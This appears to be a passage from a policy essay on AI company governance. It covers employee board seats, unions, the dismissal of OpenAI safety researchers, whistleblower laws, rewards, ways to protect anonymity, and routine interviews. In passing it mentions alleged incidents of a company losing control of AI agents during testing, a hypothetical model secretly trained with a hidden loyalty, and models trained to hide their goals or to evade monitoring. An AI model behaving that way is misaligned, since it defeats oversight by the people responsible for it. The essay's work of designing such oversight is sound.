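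Better access to information would probably do more than extra seats. Each employee director should be able to read the company's logs, its list of models and the unredacted reports of embedded evaluators without first winning a vote. In the example of the secret change to a model, an employee director with these rights could find the altered training run and present it to the board. The chief executive's allies might still outvote the director, but they could no longer claim they hadn't been told. Barring employee directors from holding shares would make them more independent, though the employees who elect them would still hold shares.

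### Bargaining while staff are still scarce

AI researchers could demand board seats without waiting for a law. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, argues that they have more power than their chief executives like to suggest. One technologist told him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to build a state-of-the-art model. Standout researchers were earning $5 million a year or more, and losing them could be fatal to a company. He suggests that researchers use this leverage to win an elected representative on the board or a works council that advises executives.

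He also thinks researchers are more willing than executives to put their values ahead of the share price. Some have resigned over safety, which supports his view, but the OpenAI staff letter is substantial evidence against it. His argument also depends on researchers being scarce. If AI systems learn to do their work, researchers will have much less bargaining power, so any who want permanent seats should ask for them before then.

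American law gives employees little help in gaining board seats. Democratic senators proposed two bills in 2018 that would have changed this. The Reward Work Act would have let employees at large companies elect a third of directors, and the Accountable Capitalism Act would have let them elect 40%. The second bill covered companies with more than $1 billion in yearly revenue, so a company would not have fallen below the threshold by automating jobs. Neither bill became law. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer write that US labour law severely restricts codetermination, which could complicate a voluntary works council.

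A single state would find it hard to require employee directors. The law of the state where a company is incorporated normally governs its board, so California might be unable to impose them on OpenAI, which is incorporated in Delaware. If Delaware imposed them, a defiant chief executive could try to reincorporate in another state. A federal law would apply in every state, so moving would not avoid it.

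AI staff have organised mainly through unions. Silicon Valley's white-collar workers have largely stayed out of them, though KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026) reports that AI is giving them new reasons to join. The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) reports that about 14,000 security guards who protect the California offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and other technology companies authorised a strike in September 2026. The guards work for contractors, so a right to elect directors that covered only a developer's own employees would exclude them.

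Google DeepMind's British staff have gone furthest in seeking union representation. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of them were seeking to join a union, partly over the company's military links. On 12 November 2026 two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. If the unions succeed, they would represent about 1,000 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). A union official accused managers of treating earlier talks as a box-ticking exercise, while the company said it had acted in good faith throughout.

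The organisers want a contractual right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on technology that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or spy on people, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026). Board seats are not their main demand. A right to refuse would protect the part of staff oversight that a minority of directors can't replace, because an engineer can refuse without winning a vote. But it would restrain the company only while the company still needed that engineer to do the work.

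## Whistleblower protection when few people can see what happens

A company can replace an engineer who refuses an order, and a board majority can outvote an employee director, but both can still tell someone outside the company. They may lose their jobs soon afterwards, and outsiders may never learn whether the disclosure was the reason. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the start of October 2026, and the company and the researchers disagree about why.

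### The dispute over the dismissals

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the hack independently. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI first accused the three of mishandling sensitive information outside the company's procedures. A week later it called their conduct a "breach of trust" and denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In a statement quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company added that the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their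 work with an outside evaluator, but it did not describe any particular violation.

The researchers replied on social media and in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had done wrong |
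| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing anything and kept his managers informed |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported an accidental click within minutes |

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, say that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was still writing its policies during it. They deny leaking a story to The Information about how hard OpenAI's newest model is to monitor. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say the company never raised with them.

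OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the information it wants to protect, and employers rarely discuss personnel cases in public. But a broad rule on sensitive information would also help an employer remove inconvenient researchers, because anyone who works with outside investigators handles such information every day. The public statements fit both explanations. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which received the letter, is in a good position to read the company's investigation and say whether the findings support the dismissals.

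The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI instead signed an agreement with METR in November, though on narrower terms than Altman had promised. The agreement makes it less likely that OpenAI wanted to end the relationship, but it does not explain why the company dismissed METR's main contact. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

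The dismissals could discourage other employees even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three. People who don't know what the three employees did wrong can't tell which of their own conversations are safe. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing clear rules on what its staff may tell outside evaluators, as requested in the letter. The rules would reveal nothing about the three cases.

### Why officials need insiders

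Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone now decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The Hugging Face hack was an exception because the victim announced it first, but the claim is much closer to the truth for incidents that stay inside the company.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI over the hack, alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial. If they are accurate, an engineer who had worked on some of the undisclosed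 incidents could save the state months by telling it which records to demand.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and that the agreement barred those who signed from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign although he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. OpenAI then released former employees from the promise and said it had never taken anyone's vested shares.

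The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* prints in full. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and protect people who go public after other channels fail. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it focuses on illegal conduct, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them.

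OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Such a hotline can work well for complaints about a careless manager, but an employee with a complaint about the chief executive would have to trust that nobody who reports to him runs it.

Going to the board was not obviously safe either. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reported that OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers that spring, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner said he had earlier received a formal warning for sending the directors a memo about weak security. In both years, the company cited the handling of information as its reason, and at least one of the researchers said the real reason was something else.

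### Whom the law protects

| Law | Who has protection | What they can report, and to whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53; to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people in the company | A lawsuit, a quick injunction and legal fees |
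| EU whistleblower directive | Staff, contractors, suppliers' workers, shareholders, directors and former staff | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026; to the company or authorities, and sometimes the public | National courts; the employer must justify its treatment of the whistleblower |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill | Current and former employees and contractors | AI-related breaches of federal law, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger; to regulators, Congress or superiors | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

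SB 53's whistleblower protections should cover many safety researchers, but they may leave out an engineer who maintains the training servers or an accountant who notices an unexplained bill for chips. A broader California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, but it does not cover reports of dangers that are legal.

SB 53's whistleblower provision does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. It would have protected an OpenAI researcher who told the attorney general about a catastrophic danger, but not one who told the evaluator METR.

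SB 53 is fairly strong where it applies. An employee has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate reasons. Citing an unspecified breach of trust would not be enough. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give each person who uses it monthly updates, and send the reports to officers and directors every quarter. They may leave out any officer or director whom a report accuses.

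In the running example, SB 53 may not treat a hidden loyalty as a catastrophic risk, so an engineer who discovered the secret change to the model might have to argue that the company had broken its published safety framework. Few people would risk their careers on that argument without first paying a lawyer for advice.

The EU directive protects more people. It also covers those who go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if reporting to them would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. However, it offers little protection to an engineer in San Francisco. Companies with fewer than 50 workers generally don't need an internal reporting channel, so a developer could avoid that duty by reducing its staff, much as it could lose its employee directors under German law.

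Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would bar companies from making people sign away its protections, a ban that would have applied to OpenAI's old exit agreements. The bill went to committee, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

All three would help a whistleblower mostly after the company has retaliated, and two of the usual remedies depend on the old job. Reinstatement is of little use if an AI system has taken over the job. A court may also award less lost pay if it accepts that the company would soon have cut the job anyway.

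### How a small group exposes its members

Suppose a regulator starts asking about the altered model, and the chief executive wants to know who talked. With no other clues, each person who knew has a 0.5% chance of being the source if 200 people knew, and a 25% chance if four did.

Extra clues also do more damage in a small group. If someone looking for a whistleblower believes that a known critic is three times as likely to talk as anyone else, the estimated chance that the critic is the source rises to only about 1.5% in a group of 200, but to 50% in a group of four.

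Access records may narrow a short list of possible whistleblowers to one person. In 2017 the news site The Intercept showed US officials a classified report it had received. The National Security Agency found that six people had printed the report, and that one of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had exchanged emails with The Intercept on her work computer. The FBI arrested her before the article appeared, and she received a prison sentence of more than five years. Leaking classified material to journalists is legally very different from reporting misconduct to a regulator, but a company could trace such a report in the same way.

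Some executives try to identify anonymous whistleblowers. In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, tried to find out who had written anonymous letters about a banker he had helped to recruit. The bank's security team asked an American law-enforcement agency for help but did not identify the writer. British regulators fined Staley about £642,000 in 2018, and he kept his job.

Staley needed his security staff to try to identify the letter's author, so they knew what he had asked for. An executive at a highly automated developer could have AI agents compare such a letter's style with every employee's writing, and check it against records of door and file access, without telling another person.

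An executive who wants to punish a whistleblower might not need to identify the source. If only four people could have been the source and AI can do their work, he could dismiss all four with little disruption and call it a reorganisation, whereas dismissing 200 people to punish one would cripple most companies and make the news.

### Keeping the names outside the company

The logs described earlier make the problem worse. An investigator needs them to find out who ordered a change to a model, but the same system can record who later opened the file and copied it. The company can't simply stop recording this, because it has to catch spies and thieves trying to steal the model's weights.

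A company could make it harder to identify whistleblowers from its access logs by having an outside custodian hold the names of people who open files. The company's own log would identify each reader only by a number. To get a name, the security team would have to give the custodian a reason, and the custodian would record the request. If someone seemed to be copying model weights, the custodian could freeze the account immediately and decide later whether to reveal its owner. It would refuse to reveal the name if the material had gone to a regulator.

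Cryptographers can split the key to the list into three parts, any two of which are needed to open it, so that the list's security does not depend on the custodian alone. The company, a court-appointed custodian and a staff representative could each hold one part. The chief executive would then have to persuade one of the other two holders to help open the list.

This should stop a careless manager from looking up a name out of curiosity. An evasive chief executive could still get around it if the company ran the login system, because he could have that system keep a second list. To prevent that, the custodian would have to run the logins itself, and staff would need a room out of view of the company's cameras where they could read records. Even then, with only four people to watch, he might learn enough by noting who had been to the room.

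A tamper-evident log can also protect a whistleblower, because an employee who sees a suspicious entry doesn't need to copy it. The employee only needs to remember its number and give it to an inspector, who can then ask the company for fifty entries, including that one, so that the request does not single it out. It would be hard to accuse the employee of mishandling documents, since they took none.

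### What rewards change

In their study of exposed frauds, Dyck and colleagues found that employees brought 17% of the cases to light, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In 82% of the cases where they could name the employee, that person reported being fired, resigning under pressure or losing responsibilities as a result.

The study found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, but only 14% in industries where they could not sue under the US False Claims Act. The Act lets anyone who knows that a company has defrauded the government sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. It applies to much of health care because the government pays so many of the bills.

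Money is the obvious explanation, but health-care workers may also be better placed to spot fraud, since a nurse can recognise a bill for treatment that nobody received. British financial regulators looked at American rewards in 2014 and advised against copying them, saying there was no evidence that rewards produced more or better information. The gap between 41% and 14% is some evidence that rewards do, though it rests on a fairly small number of cases.

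Congress set up the SEC's reward programme in 2010. A person who volunteers original information receives 10% to 30% of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million. A whistleblower who reports through a lawyer can stay anonymous, and only has to reveal their identity to the SEC before it pays the award. Compliance staff and auditors face extra conditions, which stop them from collecting rewards for information the company already pays them to report. The largest award so far was about $279 million, in 2023.

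Engineers as well as accountants can receive rewards of this kind. Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, told American and South Korean regulators in 2016 that the company was mishandling engine defects. Hyundai dismissed him and accused him of leaking trade secrets. In 2021 the US road-safety regulator paid him more than $24 million. This was 30% of what it had collected from Hyundai and its affiliate Kia, the maximum share allowed.

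If California's AI law, SB 53, paid whistleblowers the SEC's top rate of 30%, the reward from the maximum fine for one violation would be $300,000. A researcher who earns $1 million a year and expects to work for another ten years risks about $10 million by speaking out. If the researcher sees a 20% chance of collecting a reward, the reward would have to be $50 million to cover the expected loss. A similar share of the largest EU fines would be more than enough, but the EU directive doesn't require governments to pay rewards.

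Lawmakers could separate the reward from the fine. A levy on large developers could finance a fund that pays a fixed amount, say $50 million, to anyone whose information proves that a company secretly altered a model or hid a training run. The fund should be able to pay before a court case ends, because a whistleblower without a salary can't wait six years for a verdict like the one in Munich.

A determined chief executive could offer more. Paying $100 million to each of the four people who knew would cost $400 million, or 0.2% of the imaginary 300-employee developer's yearly revenue. But such payments would be hard to explain to an auditor, and anyone who took one could still go to the regulator. People who had suspected nothing would also realize from the offer that they were being asked to hide something serious.

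Rewards might lead employees to report weak suspicions in the hope of a large payment, or to wait for a problem to grow because a larger fine would bring a larger reward. A fixed sum removes the reason to wait, and paying only for information that investigators confirm discourages guesses. An employee who believes that an AI company is endangering the public may be willing to report it without a reward, but may still need the money to support a family.

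### Contractors, evaluators and accomplices

As a developer automates, its own employees become a smaller share of the people who might notice a problem. The rest include contractors who check training data, security guards, technicians at its cloud provider and the staff of outside evaluators. SB 53's whistleblower provision covers none of them. A contractor is also easier to remove than an employee, since the company can end the contract without dismissing anybody.

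A better law would protect anyone who learned about the danger through work connected with the developer, as the EU directive largely does. It would forbid the developer to pressure a cloud provider or evaluator into punishing an employee who reports the danger. It would also void any contract term that prevents an evaluator from informing a regulator, but leave limits on publication in place.

The people most likely to know about a secret order are those who helped carry it out. After automation, the only witnesses to a change in the model might be the two administrators who granted access. If they fear prosecution, protection from dismissal is not much use to them.

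Competition law has dealt with a similar problem. The US Department of Justice offers immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel that confesses and cooperates, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. An AI law could offer the same immunity to the first participant who reports a secret change to a model. The chief executive would then have to trust both administrators, and they would have to trust each other. Immunity should not extend to the person who gave the order, who could otherwise use it to escape punishment when discovery seemed likely.

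### A duty to report

Lawmakers could also require people to report. American nuclear law already requires directors and responsible officers to tell the NRC about defects that could create a substantial safety hazard, and they can face penalties if they knowingly fail to do so.

A legal duty to report lets an honest employee explain that the law required them to do it. It also makes silence risky for people who would otherwise wait for someone braver to report. If four people knew about a problem and each had to report it within 48 hours, an executive who learned that the regulator had received a report could infer little about who sent it.

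It is difficult to decide what people must report. A broad duty to report would overwhelm officials with trivial reports, and employees might avoid learning things they would have to disclose. A company could also use the duty against a critic who noticed a problem but reported it late. The duty would be fairer if it covered a few recognisable acts, such as training a model to hide its goals, switching off monitoring to conceal something, or running a frontier model without logging it. Employees should be liable only if they deliberately stay silent, and a report made in good faith should never count as a breach of confidentiality.

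Loyal accomplices would probably ignore the duty, just as they ignored the rules against altering the model. The duty would put more pressure on the people around them, such as a technician who had seen something odd but would prefer not to get involved.

### Interviews that everyone attends

Calling a regulator, visiting an evaluator's office or hiring a lawyer can expose a whistleblower before they have said anything. Scheduled interviews avoid this by making contact routine. An outside interviewer would meet alone with each employee and contractor who has access to sensitive systems, once a month, for the same length of time and with the same questions. If four people had access and one of them reported a problem, the chief executive would know that all four had met the interviewer, and each would still have a 25% chance of being the source.

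The questions should be specific. "Has anyone asked you to grant access without the usual approval?" is easier to answer than a general invitation to raise concerns, and an employee who wanted to keep quiet about such a request would have to lie.

An experiment in Bangladesh suggests that hiding who complained can greatly increase reporting. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, 2023) surveyed garment workers by telephone about their managers. For some workers, the software recorded a random share of answers as complaints whatever the worker had said, so a recorded complaint did not prove that the worker had made one. This increased reports of physical harassment by 290%, sexual harassment by 271% and threats by 45%.

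Random complaints work less well in a tiny group. If the software randomly turned 20% of answers into complaints, a group of four would have a 59% chance of at least one false complaint each month even if nothing was wrong. Random complaints are suited to estimating how common harassment is in a factory, but an AI inspector has to find a particular training run.

The inspector can instead hide which inspections follow a report. If inspections happen only after somebody reports, the chief executive can infer from an inspection that one of the four did. Suppose he thinks there is a 5% chance of a report in any month, and inspectors also arrive at random in 20% of the months without one. When they arrive, the chance that somebody reported is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20), or about 21%, so the chance that any one of the four is the source is about 5%. The inspectors would also have to examine several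 unrelated systems, because going straight to the altered training data would expose the source.

Interviews take less staff time as a company automates, because there are fewer people to interview. Interviewing 4,000 people for half an hour each month would take 2,000 hours a month, or about 12 full-time interviewers. Interviewing 300 people would take 150 hours, roughly one person's job. Most of the other substitutes, by contrast, become harder to run as AI systems do more.

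An evasive chief executive would try to control who was interviewed and what they said. He could leave an administrator off the interview list, so the interviewer should compile the list from payroll, contractors' invoices and login records. He could have AI systems listen in, so the interviews should take place off company premises, with no company phones or laptops in the room. The interviewer should work for a regulator and be free to act on what they hear, unlike Apollo's team at OpenAI, whose agreement limits what it can publish from a conversation. Everyone who leaves the company should also have a final interview, since they have less to lose by talking.

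If routine interviews, immunity and a large reward raised each administrator's chance of speaking up from 5% to 30%, the chance that both administrators in the earlier example stayed silent would fall from 90% to 49%. The chief executive would choose the two people least likely to talk, so the real chance of silence would be higher. But both would have to repeat the same false account every month to an interviewer who could compare their answers with each other and with the log.
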